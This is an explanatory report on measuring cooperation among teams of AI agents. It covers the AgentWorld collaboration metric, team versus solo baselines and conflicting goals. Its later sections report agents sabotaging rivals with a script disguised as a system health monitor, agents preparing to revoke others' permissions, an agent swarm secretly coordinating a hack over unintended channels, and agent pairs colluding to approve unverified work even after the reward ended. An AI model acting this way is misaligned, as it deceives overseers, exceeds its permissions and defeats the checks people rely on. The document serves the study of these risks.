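A comparison with a solo agent does not show how the members of a successful team shared the work. To find this out, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, trace each success back to the actions that made it possible. Their 100 main tasks take place in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills and items coordinate by chat. In one task, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard makes a magic staff from the sticks.

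An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, starts with the action that completed the task. It then works backwards through the rounds and marks every earlier action that helped to make a marked action possible. The score is

causal collaboration effectiveness = contributing actions / all actions.

In one run of the staff task, 12 of the team's 27 actions contributed, for a score of 0.44. A failed task scores 0.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average score, all tasks | Average score, successes only |
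|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | about 0.63 |

The last figure for DeepSeek can be calculated from its other two. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of agents' actions contributed to success even for the best model, but this is largely because failures count as 0. When Gemini's teams succeeded, about 61% of their actions contributed. Averaging over successes adds information beyond the success rate, which the average over all tasks mostly repeats. DeepSeek's teams succeeded least often, but when they succeeded, they wasted about as little effort as Gemini's. They may have succeeded mainly on easier tasks, so a fairer comparison would use only tasks that both models completed.

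The team score can also hide an uneven division of labour. If three agents take 10 actions each and 18 of the 30 contribute, the score is 0.6 whether each agent made six of the contributions or one made ten and the others made four each. Shu and colleagues therefore also score each agent separately, by the share of its own actions that contributed.

The judge's decisions seem fairly reliable. A person who labelled 84 actions agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of them, and two other judge models ranked the four agent models in the same order. But the measure rewards efficiency as well as cooperation, because it counts a sensible backup plan as wasted effort if the team never needs it.

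Shu and colleagues also ran a solo baseline, in which one Gemini agent had every role and item. It completed 28.6% of tasks, while the full team completed 54.3%, apparently on the same subset of 35 tasks. Teams that could not chat completed 22.9%, so communication seems to have helped here, unlike in the programming tasks. But every agent acts once per round, so a team can take at least three times as many actions as one agent, which may explain some of its advantage over the solo agent.

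Some tasks in a team benchmark may not need a team. In *DecArena* (2026), agents have to find and combine tools spread across a network. Its collaboration score has a separate version for tasks that need other agents' tools, so that tasks one agent can do alone do not inflate the result.

### Shared goals and conflicting interests

Success on a shared goal says little about how an agent behaves when interests conflict. Suppose each of n agents receives the team's result, T, as its payoff. An agent that gives the others' payoffs a weight θ (0 if it is selfish), as in the model by Yao and colleagues, tries to maximise

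T + θ × (n − 1) × T = T × (1 + θ(n − 1)).

The best choice is the one with the highest T, whatever the value of θ. A selfish agent and an altruistic one should therefore act alike, and the team's score cannot be used to tell them apart. Failure is also ambiguous, since o3 withheld information from its teammates even when it had nothing to lose by sharing.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents with shared and conflicting goals. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes how the agents shared leads, built tools and began to specialise. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21, but the two groups used different amounts of computing and searched different areas.

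The results were very different when Anthropic told agents on one computer system to rewrite the same program in different languages. The agents didn't know about one another at first. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), they began fighting within four hours of noticing one another. 一水 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a script that kept shutting down its rivals' processes and disguised it as a system health monitor. A Mythos model, from the same family as the agents that had worked well together in the security search, prepared to revoke its rivals' permissions.

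These goals were incompatible, so the agents had less to gain from cooperating than players in a social dilemma do. Even so, the experiment shows that developers can't use how well agents divide up a shared task to predict how they will handle a conflict.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation within a group can also harm people outside it, as in price-fixing. Suppose two shops sell ten customers the same product, which costs the shops $4 per unit. Each shop charges either $10 or $8. Customers choose the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal.

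| Prices | Profit of each shop | Total paid by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | $30 and $30 | $100 |
| One charges $10, the other $8 | $0 and $40 | $80 |
| Both charge $8 | $20 and $20 | $80 |

For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $10 is the cooperative move. A benchmark that scored only the shops would give price-fixing a welfare efficiency of 1 and competition a welfare efficiency of 0. But the shops' extra $20 comes entirely from their customers, so the gain disappears once the total includes the customers.

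Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. OpenAI researchers said at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that the agents had communicated through unintended channels. A test of teamwork could have rated these agents highly, since they shared information and worked towards the same goal. The foundation argues that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group, and that developers will find it difficult to encourage cooperation without also encouraging collusion.

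In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied how long this kind of cooperation lasts. Two agents had to check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, and they earned a reward that favoured approval. Pairs of GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite learned to accept each other's unverified work. Some continued after the researcher told them the reward had stopped.

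Without the reward, replacing one member of the pair ended the collusion, though the remaining agent still accepted some unverified work, which the newcomer never did. With the reward, collusion formed again, even when the newcomer was a different model. In a game benchmark, cooperation that continued after its incentive was gone and spread to new partners would look robust, but here it left anyone who relied on the checks unprotected.

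Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, but a partial memory was often enough to sustain it. Repairing the checking process also worked. Once they could verify the work properly, former colluders rejected planted errors as reliably as new agents did.
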